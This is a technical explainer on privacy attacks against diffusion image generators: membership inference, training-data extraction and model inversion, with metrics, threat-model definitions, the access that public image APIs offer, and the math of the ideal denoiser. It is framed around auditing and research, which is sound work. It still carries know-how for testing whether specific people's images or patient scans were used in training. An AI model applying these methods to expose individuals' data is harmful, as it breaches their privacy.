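# Grey-box attacks on trained generative models: query access, architecture-agnostic membership tests and model inversion

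## How diffusion models are trained, and how leaks from them are measured

A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning that it learns from examples and produces new ones that resemble them. It makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all work this way, and medical researchers train their own diffusion models on patient scans.

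Someone who can query a trained diffusion model can sometimes tell whether a particular image was in its training set, and can occasionally recover a training image they never had. How much they learn depends partly on whether they can see only the finished images, the model's intermediate noise predictions as well (grey-box access), or also its weights.

### Training and generation

Training starts by spoiling good images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that much of the later work follows. They add Gaussian noise to an image over 1,000 steps. At step t the image shrinks slightly and takes on noise of variance β_t, and β_t rises along a fixed schedule from 0.0001 to 0.02. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, nobody has to run the steps one by one. A single formula jumps from the clean image x_0 to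 its noised version at any timestep:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε, where σ_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t

Here ε is a fresh array of standard Gaussian noise, the same size as the image, and ᾱ_t is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t). On the schedule above, the mixture at timestep 100 is about 0.95 parts image to 0.32 parts noise. At timestep 500 it is about 0.28 to 0.96, and at timestep 1,000 less than a hundredth of the image remains.

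The denoiser is the network that takes x_t and t and predicts ε. Write its prediction as ε̂(x_t, t). One training step picks an image, a random timestep and a random ε, mixes them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

The whole training loss is this quantity averaged over images, timesteps and noise. The network receives only the mixture of image and noise, so it has to separate the two to predict the noise well. Each noise prediction therefore also gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − σ_t · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t, which comes from rearranging the first formula.

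Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise at timestep 1,000 and applies, once per timestep,

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/σ_t) · ε̂(x_t, t)) + s_t · z

where α_t = 1 − β_t, z is new random noise, and s_t sets how much of it to put back (Ho and colleagues use s_t² = β_t or a slightly smaller value, and add none at the last step). An image therefore costs 1,000 passes through the denoiser, though newer sampling methods need far fewer. A membership test can get by with one or two passes, since it has no need to generate anything. In a model that takes text prompts, the prompt goes into the denoiser as a third input.

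Some recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction to move a sample on its way from noise to data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats velocity prediction and noise prediction as mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process. A query to a flow-matching model returns a velocity rather than a noise estimate, but the two carry much the same information.

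### Latent diffusion models

Running a denoiser over every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces this by training in two stages. The first stage trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into a near-copy of the image. Compressing each side by a factor of eight turns a 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid. The second stage trains the diffusion model with the same loss as before, but on the latent instead of the image. To generate an image, the model denoises a random latent and passes the result through the decoder once.

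Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so the tester's image must pass through an encoder, which discards detail, before it reaches the denoiser. In *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) ran the same membership tests on pixel-based and latent models, using the same split of images, and every test did worse on the latent models. They suspect that the autoencoder, rather than the diffusion process, causes the difference.

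### Two ways to leak

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in the training set. Model inversion means using a trained model to recover training examples, or features of them, that the attacker does not already have, though writers also use the term in other senses.

Suppose a clinic trains an image generator on the brain scans of its epilepsy patients. An insurer that already has an applicant's scan checks whether the model responds to it as it does to its training images. This is membership inference, and it gives a yes-or-no answer. A stranger who has no scans gets the model to produce a recognisable copy of a patient's brain scan. This is data extraction, a form of model inversion. Both are called attacks, whoever carries them out. Ntumba explains in an Imperial College London article on medical AI that "attack" here means testing what a model reveals, not hacking.

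Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, rank extraction as the strongest of these attacks and call membership inference a mild breach. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, however, point out that membership may reveal little when the training set is a general population but reveals a diagnosis when it is a narrow cohort. In their example, a model predicts whether cancer immunotherapy will work, so anyone in its training data has cancer.

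Removing the name from a scan does not solve this. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that re-identified patients from the shape of their brains with 100% accuracy. Medical generators also reproduce scans they were trained on. For *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on CT, MR and X-ray images and had each model generate as many samples as it had training images. On average, they classed 68.7% of the samples as copies of a patient's data and found copies of 37.2% of the training images. By the same cut-off, about 5% of training images had a "copy" among real scans held out of training, so some of the matches are chance resemblances, though far from most. The researchers could also compare samples with the training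 set, which an outsider would not have.

Creators usually have the work in question and want to know whether a company trained a model on it, which is what a membership test tries to determine. Extraction also matters to them, because a model that outputs a near-copy raises a separate copyright problem. Nasr and colleagues recovered images ranging from photographs of individual people to trademarked company logos.

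Do and Alabi (2026) note in *DIME* that when a company says it has deleted a person's data on request, an outsider generally cannot check this without some way to test the model itself. Regulators are interested in such tests too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", according to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. In webinar slides the following spring, the EDPB (2025) listed resistance to membership inference and to model inversion among the things to examine when a developer claims that a model is anonymous.

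### Scores and thresholds

A membership test boils the model's answers about an image down to one number, the membership score. The simplest score is the training loss. The tester adds noise to the image, asks the denoiser to predict it, and measures the error. Training pushes that error down on members, so a low error hints at membership. The tester then picks a threshold and calls every image at or below it a member. (Some tests run the scale the other way, with high scores for members. Nothing else changes.)

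To measure how well a test works, researchers need images that they already know were or were not used in training. They take a model with a documented training set, score some members and some held-out images from the same source, and compare the two groups. Here are invented scores for ten images from each group, lowest first.

| Group | Membership scores (lower = more member-like) |
|---|---|
| Members | 12, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 22, 26, 29 |
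| Held-out images | 11, 19, 23, 25, 28, 31, 33, 34, 36, 39 |

With a threshold of 22, the test catches eight of the ten members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also wrongly flags the held-out images that scored 11 and 19, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members caught and the share of held-out images not flagged. Both shares are 80% here, so balanced accuracy is also 80%. Thresholds of 18 and 29 each give 75%, and no threshold gives more than 80%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the highest balanced accuracy at any threshold, which here is 80%.

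The AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a single threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one member and one held-out image, in which the member has the lower score. Here that is 81 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 81%, where guessing would give 50%. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other.

TPR at 1% FPR is the fraction of members the test finds while wrongly flagging at most 1% of held-out images. With only ten held-out images, one mistake gives an FPR of 10%, so the test can't make any. The threshold must therefore be below 11, and no member scores that low, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

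So a test with an AUC of 81% cannot identify a single member with confidence. The cause is one held-out image, which scores 11, perhaps because it shows a plain sky that any denoiser would handle well. If it scored 30 instead, the AUC would rise to 91% and the TPR at 1% FPR would rise from zero to 60%. Ten images are far too few to measure TPR at 1% FPR. With a hundred held-out images, one false positive gives an FPR of 1%, and a stable estimate needs many more images than that.

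### Fair averages, few detections

Published results from Do and Alabi, who ran the loss test on several diffusion models, show the same pattern. On a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the test had an AUC of 80.64% and a TPR of 1.60% at 1% FPR. Flagging images at random would have given a TPR of 1%. The AUC and TPR were 84.38% and 6.59% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and 73.50% and 5.67% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The loss test therefore looks worse on CelebA than on ImageNet by AUC, but better by TPR at 1% FPR.

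The second measure is also less reliable. In the same ImageNet experiments, a test that averages the denoiser's outputs over several noised copies of an image had a TPR at 1% FPR of 9.33% with ten copies and 1.87% with thirty, while its AUC fell only from 89.41% to 87.45%. More averaging should not make a test five times worse. Do and Alabi attribute the swing to the difficulty of reliably estimating the extreme end of the scores at this resolution. A difference of a few points on this measure deserves little weight unless the evaluation set is large.

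Membership tests need a very low false-positive rate (FPR) because most images that anyone might test were never in the training set. If an auditor checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are members, the invented test with its threshold at 22 would flag 80 members and 1,980 non-members. Even a good test that finds half of all members at 1% FPR would flag 50 members and 99 non-members. About two in three of those accusations would be false, so even a 1% limit may be too lenient.

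*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging tests this way and recommends an FPR of 0.1% or lower. It uses the example of the loss test on an image classifier, which had a balanced accuracy of 60% but found no members at 0.1% FPR. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the ones most strongly predicted to be members, the test was right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it predicted to be non-members, it was right every time. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports a similar case, in which two tests both had an AUC of about 81% but one of them failed at low false-positive rates.

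A test with a TPR of 1.60% misses more than 98 of every 100 training images. If someone asks a company to delete their photograph and such a test then fails to flag it, that is almost no evidence that the company removed it.

Averages can also understate the risk to individuals. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC would be close to that of pure guessing, despite the complete breach for those few users. Knolle and colleagues found real cases in medical classifiers. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, then measured how well a test could distinguish the models trained on each patient's data from the rest. Some patients were almost perfectly exposed even where the overall AUC was near guessing. With one large model for skin images, about one patient in ten had an individual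 AUC of 95% or more.

These were diagnostic models, so the one-in-ten figure is not evidence about diffusion models. The problem with the measure still applies to them, and TPR at 1% FPR only partly fixes it. That metric gives the share of members that a test catches on one trained model, but it doesn't show which people would be exposed again if the model were retrained. Finding that out requires training the model many times, which is expensive, so most evaluations use a single trained model.

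## Defining the attacker's access and aims

A membership test with an AUC of 0.90 is a serious problem if anyone can run it through a website, but a smaller one if it requires the company's own copy of the model. Anyone who reports such a figure therefore needs to describe the threat model, which covers what the attacker could send to the model, what came back, what the attacker already knew and what they wanted to find out.

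### The membership game

Researchers usually write the threat model for membership inference as a game between an attacker and a "challenger", who stands in for whoever trained the model. In the version that Do and Alabi use:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of images and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a random image from the training set. On tails, they draw a new image from the same population.
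3. The attacker receives the image but not the result of the flip.
4. The attacker may query the model up to q times and may draw more images from the population.
5. The attacker guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker without access to the model still wins half the time by guessing. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the attacker's advantage as (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the chance of winning and g is the chance of winning without access to the model. With a fair coin, g is 1/2 and the advantage is 2p − 1, which equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The invented test from the previous section, with its threshold at 22, wins 80% of the time, so its advantage is 60%.

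Step 2 determines whose risk the game measures. If the challenger picks images at random, the game measures the average risk across images. If the image is fixed in advance, it measures the risk to the person in that image. Salem and colleagues also describe games in which the attacker picks the image. A sensible attacker would pick an unusual image that the model would handle badly unless it had trained on it, so this version comes close to the worst case. Most published results for diffusion models come from games with randomly chosen images.

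The right answer can also depend on whether the game is about an image or a person. Suppose a clinic trained on three scans from a patient, and an insurer holds another that the clinic never used. The right answer for the insurer's scan is "non-member" in a game about images, but "member" in a game about people. Salem and colleagues separate the two by asking whether a *record* or a *subject* was in the training set.

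### Counting queries

Do and Alabi count each pass through the denoiser as one query, in which the attacker submits one input with one timestep and receives the predicted noise. If the attacker submits a photograph at timestep 10, the whole array of predicted noise counts as one query. If the attacker mixes the photograph with ten different draws of noise and submits all ten mixtures at timestep 10, that is ten queries.

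More queries don't necessarily make a better test. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, compared five tests on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The plain loss test used the most queries, 20 per image, and had the lowest AUC, 85.39%. Another test reached 91.90% with two queries per image.

Some tests query a second model for comparison. One of Joseph and Hoshen's tests needs one query to the target model and one to an earlier version of it. A report should give the two counts separately, since the target model's owner can see or limit only the queries to that model.

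One request to an image service may trigger dozens of passes through the denoiser, and the caller sees none of the intermediate results. Fifty requests can therefore differ greatly from fifty queries to the denoiser, both in computation and in what they reveal.

### What people mean by "grey-box"

Most researchers agree that a black-box attacker sees only a model's outputs and that a white-box attacker has full access to the model. "Grey-box" covers the levels of access in between, and researchers differ on what it includes.

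Salem and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who can query the model and knows something about how its developer built it, such as the architecture, some training settings or the public model the developer started from. This attacker may never see an intermediate result. In *A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the term for an attacker who can see intermediate results, such as half-denoised images. In *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition, except that the attacker chooses the timesteps at which to see these results. They call this the mainstream setting for membership tests on diffusion models.

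Under Do and Alabi's definition of grey-box access, the attacker can choose any input and timestep and receive the noise prediction, but has no access to weights, gradients or internal activations. Rao and colleagues define it more loosely, writing that grey-box attacks "in general" have "access to weights and/or internal representations". Their own test needs only the noise prediction, so it would also fit Do and Alabi's definition.

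The same attack can be labelled differently in different papers. Nasr and colleagues recognise only black-box and white-box attackers, and count anyone who can make the model denoise an image of their choice as white-box, so they describe their loss-based membership tests as white-box. Rao and colleagues list the Nasr paper among the grey-box attacks. Each label is correct under its own definition, but a reader who compares "grey-box results" across papers may be comparing attackers with quite different powers.

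Half-denoised images and noise predictions may sound interchangeable, and under ideal conditions an attacker can turn one into the other. Take the generation formula from the previous section and suppose that the sampler adds no fresh noise. Rearranging it gives

ε̂(x_t, t) = (σ_t/β_t) · (x_t − √α_t · x_(t−1))

An attacker who has two successive states and knows the noise schedule can calculate the noise prediction. However, the calculation multiplies any errors in the states by roughly σ_t/β_t, which is about 155 at timestep 100 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. If the states are saved as ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, rounding alone typically shifts each value of the recovered prediction by about 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so much of the fine detail that a membership test needs would be lost.

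A larger difference is that those states belong to an image the model is making, so watching them isn't enough to test a particular photograph. The attacker has to be able to put a noised copy of that photograph into the process.

It is better to state the exact query and the exact answer than to rely on the label. A usable statement might read:

> For each image, the tester submits ten noised copies at timestep 100 and receives the predicted noise for each in full precision. The tester knows the noise schedule but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or activations. The tester chose the timestep and threshold using 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, none of which appear in the final evaluation. The tester aims to decide whether the model trained on that exact image.

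Another researcher could rerun this test or point out which part of it is unrealistic. They couldn't do either with "we assume grey-box access".

### What the attacker wants

The same access can serve several aims, and the main ones differ in how much of the image the attacker starts with. The attacker has the whole image in membership inference, part of it in image completion, and none of it in data extraction. Nasr and colleagues count an image as extractable only if a method that never receives the image can produce a near-copy of it.

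"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" also tested the middle case, in which the attacker already has part of an image. It hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had a diffusion model fill in each one 5,000 times. It then divided the model's loss on each attempt at timestep 100 by the loss of another model that had not trained on the image, and kept the ten attempts per image with the best scores. These were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on the image than when the experiment was repeated with models that had not.

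The repeat is essential because a model given half a photograph of a blue sky can fill in the rest correctly without having seen that photograph. Salem and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, in which an unknown attribute has only one possible value. An attacker will always guess that value correctly but learn nothing from the model.

The names for these aims are also inconsistent. Nasr and colleagues use "data reconstruction" to mean completing a partly known image. Salem and colleagues use the term for recovering training examples in general, and call the recovery of missing parts "attribute inference".

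Other attackers try to learn something about the training data as a whole rather than about any single image. This is called property inference, and Salem and colleagues note that an auditor could use it to check whether a group is under-represented. In model stealing, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. This reveals no training data directly, but an attacker who succeeds can run every white-box test on the copy.

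### What each interface makes possible

Other generative models work differently, so their useful intermediate outputs differ too. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the latent code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token.

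| What the attacker submits | What comes back | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Finished image | Whether repeated requests give near-identical images; how close any output comes to a given image |
| A prompt and a seed | Finished image | The same, plus the effect of changing the prompt while the starting noise stays fixed |
| An image and a strength setting | Finished image | How far the image moves when the service noises and denoises it |
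| A prompt and a choice of timesteps | Half-denoised images | How an output develops; noise predictions, if successive states are exact |
| A noised image and a timestep | Noise prediction | The training loss, an estimate of the clean image, and the size of the prediction |
| An image, to a VAE | Latent code and reconstruction | The reconstruction error and a lower bound on the image's probability |
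| An image, to a GAN's discriminator | Real-or-fake score | A membership score, since discriminators tend to favour images they trained on |
| A text, to a language model | Probability of each token | The probability of the whole text, and so its training loss |

Someone who has the weights can do everything in the table that applies to their model, and can compute gradients as well.

The seed is the number that fixes a generator's random choices. The strength setting controls how much noise the software adds to an image before denoising it again. Strength runs from 0 to 1 in an open-source version of this feature, according to Keras' *StableDiffusion3ImageToImage model* documentation. At 1, the software adds the maximum noise, essentially ignores the supplied image and runs every denoising step.

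The VAE row depends on getting more than the code. Fu and colleagues give latent codes as an example of grey-box access, but a code alone doesn't show how well the model reproduces an image. With the reconstruction and the encoder's means and spreads, the attacker can compute the VAE's training objective:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the latent code. The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises codes far from the distribution the VAE draws from to generate new images.

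A GAN's discriminator isn't needed after training, so a real attacker is unlikely to have it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged this but gave the attacker the discriminator when they compared GANs with diffusion models. The attacker still found fewer than 30% of GAN members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 50% for diffusion models. The extra access doesn't explain this gap, because it could only help the attack on GANs.

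Token probabilities are the most convenient of these outputs. The attacker can multiply them to get the model's exact probability for a text, without averaging over noise or choosing a timestep. Lian and colleagues note that researchers have used token probabilities to attack image generators that work token by token. These attacks don't transfer directly to diffusion models, which don't produce such a sequence of probabilities.

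### What the attacker already knows

An attacker needs a threshold to turn a membership score into a decision, and researchers normally choose it using data that a real attacker might not have. Rao and colleagues set theirs on a held-out validation set. Joseph and Hoshen chose the noise level that gave the highest AUC on a separate set of labelled images. Do and Alabi allow the attacker calibration data that may include known members and non-members of the target model's training set, although in their own formal game the attacker gets only fresh draws from the population.

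An attack that needs labelled members, meaning examples known to be in the training set, assumes a lot about the attacker's access. A photographer who wants to know whether a company trained on her work does not usually have a list of other images the company used.

Non-members are easier to find, because a photograph taken after the model's release can't have been in its training set. If she scores 1,000 such photographs and sets the threshold so that no more than ten of them pass, she has a false-positive rate of about 1%, at least for photographs like those. New photographs may differ from old ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. She can't learn from these photographs how many members the test would catch or which timestep works best. Rao and colleagues found that the useful range of timesteps depends on both the data and the noise schedule.

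Known members must come from a published training set, a developer who cooperates, or a similar model that the tester trains. Settings from a similar model may not suit the target. Anyone reporting a result should say which of these sources they used and how many labelled images they used.

Lian and colleagues make a related assumption, that the attacker has the entire pool of images, both members and non-members, and only has to work out which are which. This suits an experiment, but an outsider would normally have only a handful of images.

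Knowledge about the model can matter more than the number of queries. Joseph and Hoshen tested versions of Stable Diffusion that had been further trained, or fine-tuned, on small image collections. A rival test that used each image's true caption and 15 queries found 44.04% of members at 1% FPR in the version fine-tuned on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Their own test found 96.60% without captions, using one query to the original model and one to the fine-tuned model and subtracting the original's loss from the fine-tuned model's. The attacker's main advantage was a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, background knowledge of the kind Salem and colleagues call grey-box. Joseph and Hoshen point out that such copies are often unavailable, and that the method can't identify images used to train the original model.

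Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker targeting a text-to-image model knows the captions of some training images, and say they did this to study the worst case. The attacker's copy of an image may also differ from the version used in training. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on random square crops of non-square images, so the attacker's full image may never have been used whole.

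### What public services offer

Do and Alabi say their test suits hosted services that limit or charge for queries, provided callers can submit a noised input and a timestep and get the denoiser's output. Fu and colleagues also call grey-box access practical, arguing that some providers keep the weights private but let users work with intermediate results. The documentation of the major image services contains little evidence that they offer this kind of access.

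OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for the company's image service, listed no seed, strength, timestep or noise prediction as of May 2026. Callers could supply a prompt, images to edit and a mask marking the area to change. They could also request up to three previews before the final image, but couldn't tie them to chosen timesteps. OpenAI's *Image Streaming* describes each preview as image data "suitable for rendering", so callers receive a picture and not the model's internal state. For one of its models, OpenAI also reports how many tokens an image used, but not their probabilities. The newer models in OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide from September 2026, also generate and edit images and return finished pictures.

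Other services commonly let callers set a seed. Adobe's *Firefly API (V3)* allows a separate seed for each variation of an image. Stability AI's *StabilityAI REST API* accepts a seed and returns it with the finished image. Callers using one of its slower services, which enlarges images, can check only whether the job is still running or complete. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [FLEX] (recommended for editing)* accepts a seed, reference images and a setting of 1 to 50 generation steps, but lists no strength setting or intermediate outputs.

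The closest match to a membership query is image-to-image generation with a strength setting. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, callers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large can supply an image, a prompt, a strength and a seed, which lets them insert their own image into the process at an approximate noise level. But they receive only the final image, decoded into pixels after many denoising steps, so they can't isolate a single noise prediction. Setting the seed makes the noise repeatable, but the caller still can't see it. Tests that work from finished images are possible, but they are black-box tests and need different scores.

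Request limits also restrict which attacks are practical. Stability AI allows 150 requests every ten seconds. Nasr and colleagues generated 175 million images in their search for training images in Stable Diffusion, which would take about 135 days at that rate with one image per request. A membership test on one photograph would stay far below the limit.

The services that document their interfaces in detail do not offer the access that most of these tests need. Joseph and Hoshen wrote in October 2026 that attacks that query intermediate denoising states "generally assume local access to the model". In their view, "grey-box" often describes the method rather than a limit on the attacker's access. The researcher has the whole model but uses only its predictions, which takes much less computation than a full white-box analysis.

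Grey-box tests are less relevant to strangers on the internet, but some people can still run them. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion and query its denoiser as often as they like. If a clinic fine-tunes such a model on patient scans and publishes the result, anyone who downloads it has white-box access and can also compare it with the original model. A grey-box test then gives a minimum for the leakage, because a determined attacker could also use the gradients.

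Auditors can have this access without seeing the model's weights. A developer could run the model on its own machines and give an auditor an interface that returns noise predictions for chosen inputs, up to an agreed number of queries. The developer could also supply the labelled members that an outsider lacks. Developers can run the same tests before release, when they can still retrain the model or decide not to publish it.

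This kind of audit measures the model, though, not the service around it. Stability AI blurs outputs that break its content rules, and it has an error message for uploads that show a public figure. OpenAI's reference includes a field for the revised prompt that DALL-E 3 used in place of the caller's. Each of these can change what an outsider can learn, so an auditor who wants to know the risk from ordinary users has to test the public interface as well.

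## Why a denoiser's answers depend on its training images

For any fixed set of training images, a short formula gives the best possible noise prediction at every input. This formula explains why a small noise prediction suggests that an image was in the training set, and why some held-out images get small predictions too.

### The best possible denoiser

Suppose a developer trains on n images, x_1 to x_n. Take a single timestep, and write ᾱ and σ for ᾱ_t and σ_t. When the denoiser receives a noisy input g, any of the training images could be its source, given the right noise. For image x_i, that noise would have to be

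ε_i = (g − √ᾱ · x_i) / σ

The denoiser has to give one answer for g, although the correct answer depends on which image g came from. The answer with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the n candidates, with each weighted by the probability that its image was the source. Do and Alabi derive this by minimising the training loss separately at each possible input. The result is

ε*(g, t) = (g − m(g)) / σ, where m(g) = √ᾱ · (r_1 x_1 + … + r_n x_n)

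So the ideal denoiser returns the gap between its input and a weighted average of the shrunken training images, divided by σ. The weights come from the bell curve of the noise:

r_i = exp(−‖g − √ᾱ · x_i‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖g − √ᾱ · x_j‖² / 2σ²)

The weights are a softmax, meaning each is an exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The formula does not depend on the network's design. It also holds for latent diffusion models, with latents in place of images, although the autoencoder seems to weaken the signal in practice.

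As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image takes all the weight. To see this, compare two images whose shrunken versions lie at distances D_i and D_k from g:

r_k / r_i = exp(−(D_k² − D_i²) / 2σ²)

Suppose the squared distances from the noisy input to two training images differ by 1. At σ = 1, the farther image has 61% as much weight as the nearer one. At σ = 0.3 it has 0.4%, and at σ = 0.1 it has about 2 parts in 10²². As σ approaches 0, the farther image's relative weight approaches 0 unless the two distances are exactly equal.

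Images contain thousands of pixel values, so the squared distances between them are large and one image can carry most of the weight even under heavy noise. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, calculated bounds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, at least 95% of the weight stayed on a noised training image's own original, with 95% probability, as long as σ/√ᾱ was at most 2.25. Ho and colleagues' noise schedule reaches that ratio at about timestep 420. In a larger training set the nearest neighbours are closer, so the weight starts to spread to other images at lower noise.

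### From noise prediction to membership

A tester can submit an image x without adding any noise, shrunk by √ᾱ to match what the denoiser saw in training. If x is a training image and the others are far away, m(g) equals √ᾱ · x and the ideal response is zero. If x is not a training image, and the nearest one, x_j, takes all the weight, the response has length

√ᾱ · ‖x − x_j‖ / σ

The length of the predicted noise is roughly the distance to the nearest training image divided by σ. Rao and colleagues use this length as the membership score in their test, SimA. They submit the image without shrinking it, so a training image scores about σ/2 times its own length instead of exactly zero.

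The score measures closeness to the training data, not membership. If a company trained on a slightly cropped or recompressed copy of a photograph, the original may also get a small response. A photographer would probably welcome that result, but it is an error in the membership game, where only the exact training images count as members.

Rao and colleagues also describe the mechanism as a landscape, formed by adding together Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centered on each shrunken training image. The ideal noise prediction is −σ times the slope of the logarithm of this sum. It therefore points away from m(g), which they call the local mean, and subtracting it moves the input uphill. The slope is zero at a peak. When the training images are far apart compared with σ, each one has its own peak.

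The older loss test measures the same gap. If the tester adds noise ε to the image and subtracts the ideal prediction from ε, the noise cancels and leaves (m(g) − √ᾱ · x)/σ. The only difference is that m(g) now comes from a noisy input. Rao and colleagues describe SimA as the loss test with the noise set to zero.

### An example with two training points

Take "images" that are single numbers, with a training set of just −1 and +1. Let ᾱ = 0.99, so √ᾱ is about 0.995 and σ is 0.1. The schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches this noise level at about timestep 28. If the tester submits √ᾱ · x, the formula reduces to

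ε* = 9.95 · (x − tanh(99x))

where tanh is a function that passes through zero and quickly levels off at +1 on the right and −1 on the left.

At x = 1, the training point +1 has essentially all the weight and the response is 0. At x = 0.5, the same point still has all the weight, but it is half a unit away, so the response is −4.97. A threshold of 1 on the size of the response would classify both points correctly.

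At x = 0, the two training points are equally far away, so each gets half the weight. Their average is 0, the same as the query, so the response is 0. SimA would classify this point as a member with full confidence, although no point between −1 and +1 is farther from the training data.

### How often real images fall between training images

Rao and colleagues expected such false positives but argue that they should be rare. They reason that in high dimensions, most flat places other than the peaks should be saddle points, where the landscape rises in some directions and falls in others. The point halfway between two distant peaks, for example, is the lowest point on the line that joins them but the highest in directions perpendicular to it. If realistic images lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible images, such a midpoint would usually lie off the surface. The average of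 two unrelated photographs is a double exposure, which few people would submit for testing.

The example gives another reason to expect few such errors. Near x = 1, the response stays below 1 between about 0.9 and 1.1. Near x = 0, it stays below 1 only between about −0.001 and 0.001, a range 100 times narrower, so a held-out point would have to land almost exactly halfway to cause an error.

The argument is weaker when a held-out image lies among many similar training images, the case that concerns Do and Alabi. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of passport photographs, all with the same framing and lighting. The average of several similar faces still looks much like a face, so a real held-out photograph could lie close to it. Although no single training image matches that photograph, the noise prediction is small because the photograph's differences from the training images cancel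 out.

If the noise is large compared with the spacing of the cluster, the held-out image may even sit on a true peak. *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2015) describes equal Gaussian bumps at the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Narrow bumps give one peak near each corner, but wide bumps merge into a single peak at the centre, where there is no data point. In the two-point example, the peaks merge once ᾱ falls to 0.5, at about timestep 260, and after that x = 0 is the only point with a response of zero.

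Extra peaks can also appear before the bumps merge, but they are a minor concern. Three equal bumps can produce a very shallow fourth peak at the centre, and *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes* (Okahara, 2026) proves that they never produce more than four. The fourth peak exists only over a narrow range of widths, and Carreira-Perpiñán reports that small shifts in the points remove it. His review also describes the geometry of peaks in high dimensions as poorly understood, so the claim about saddle points is plausible but unproven.

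Rao and colleagues cite SimA's TPR at 1% FPR as evidence that midpoints are rare in practice. This evidence is indirect, because the metric counts held-out images with low scores but doesn't show whether an image scored low because it was easy to denoise, nearly a copy of a training image, or in the middle of a cluster.

### Splitting the error into bias and crowding

The false positive at x = 0 arises because averaging hides how far apart the training points are. Do and Alabi recover the missing information by taking the squared distances before averaging. Pick a training image at random according to the weights r_i, shrink it by √ᾱ and call the result Y. Their measure of error is the average squared distance between Y and the shrunken test image:

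M = E‖Y − √ᾱ · x‖²

To split M in two, write Y − √ᾱ · x as (Y − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − √ᾱ · x), where E[Y] is the average of Y. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because Y − E[Y] averages to zero. That leaves

M = ‖E[Y] − √ᾱ · x‖² + E‖Y − E[Y]‖² = σ²B² + V

The bias term, σ²B², is the squared distance from the test image to the local mean. B is the length of the ideal noise prediction, so SimA already measures this term. The crowding term, V, is the spread of the training images that share the weight. The split is exact for the ideal denoiser.

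| x | Weight on −1 | Weight on +1 | Response | Bias term | Crowding | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −4.97 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −7.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*Values for the two-point example, rounded. "0" and "1" in the weight columns are accurate to more than 40 decimal places.*

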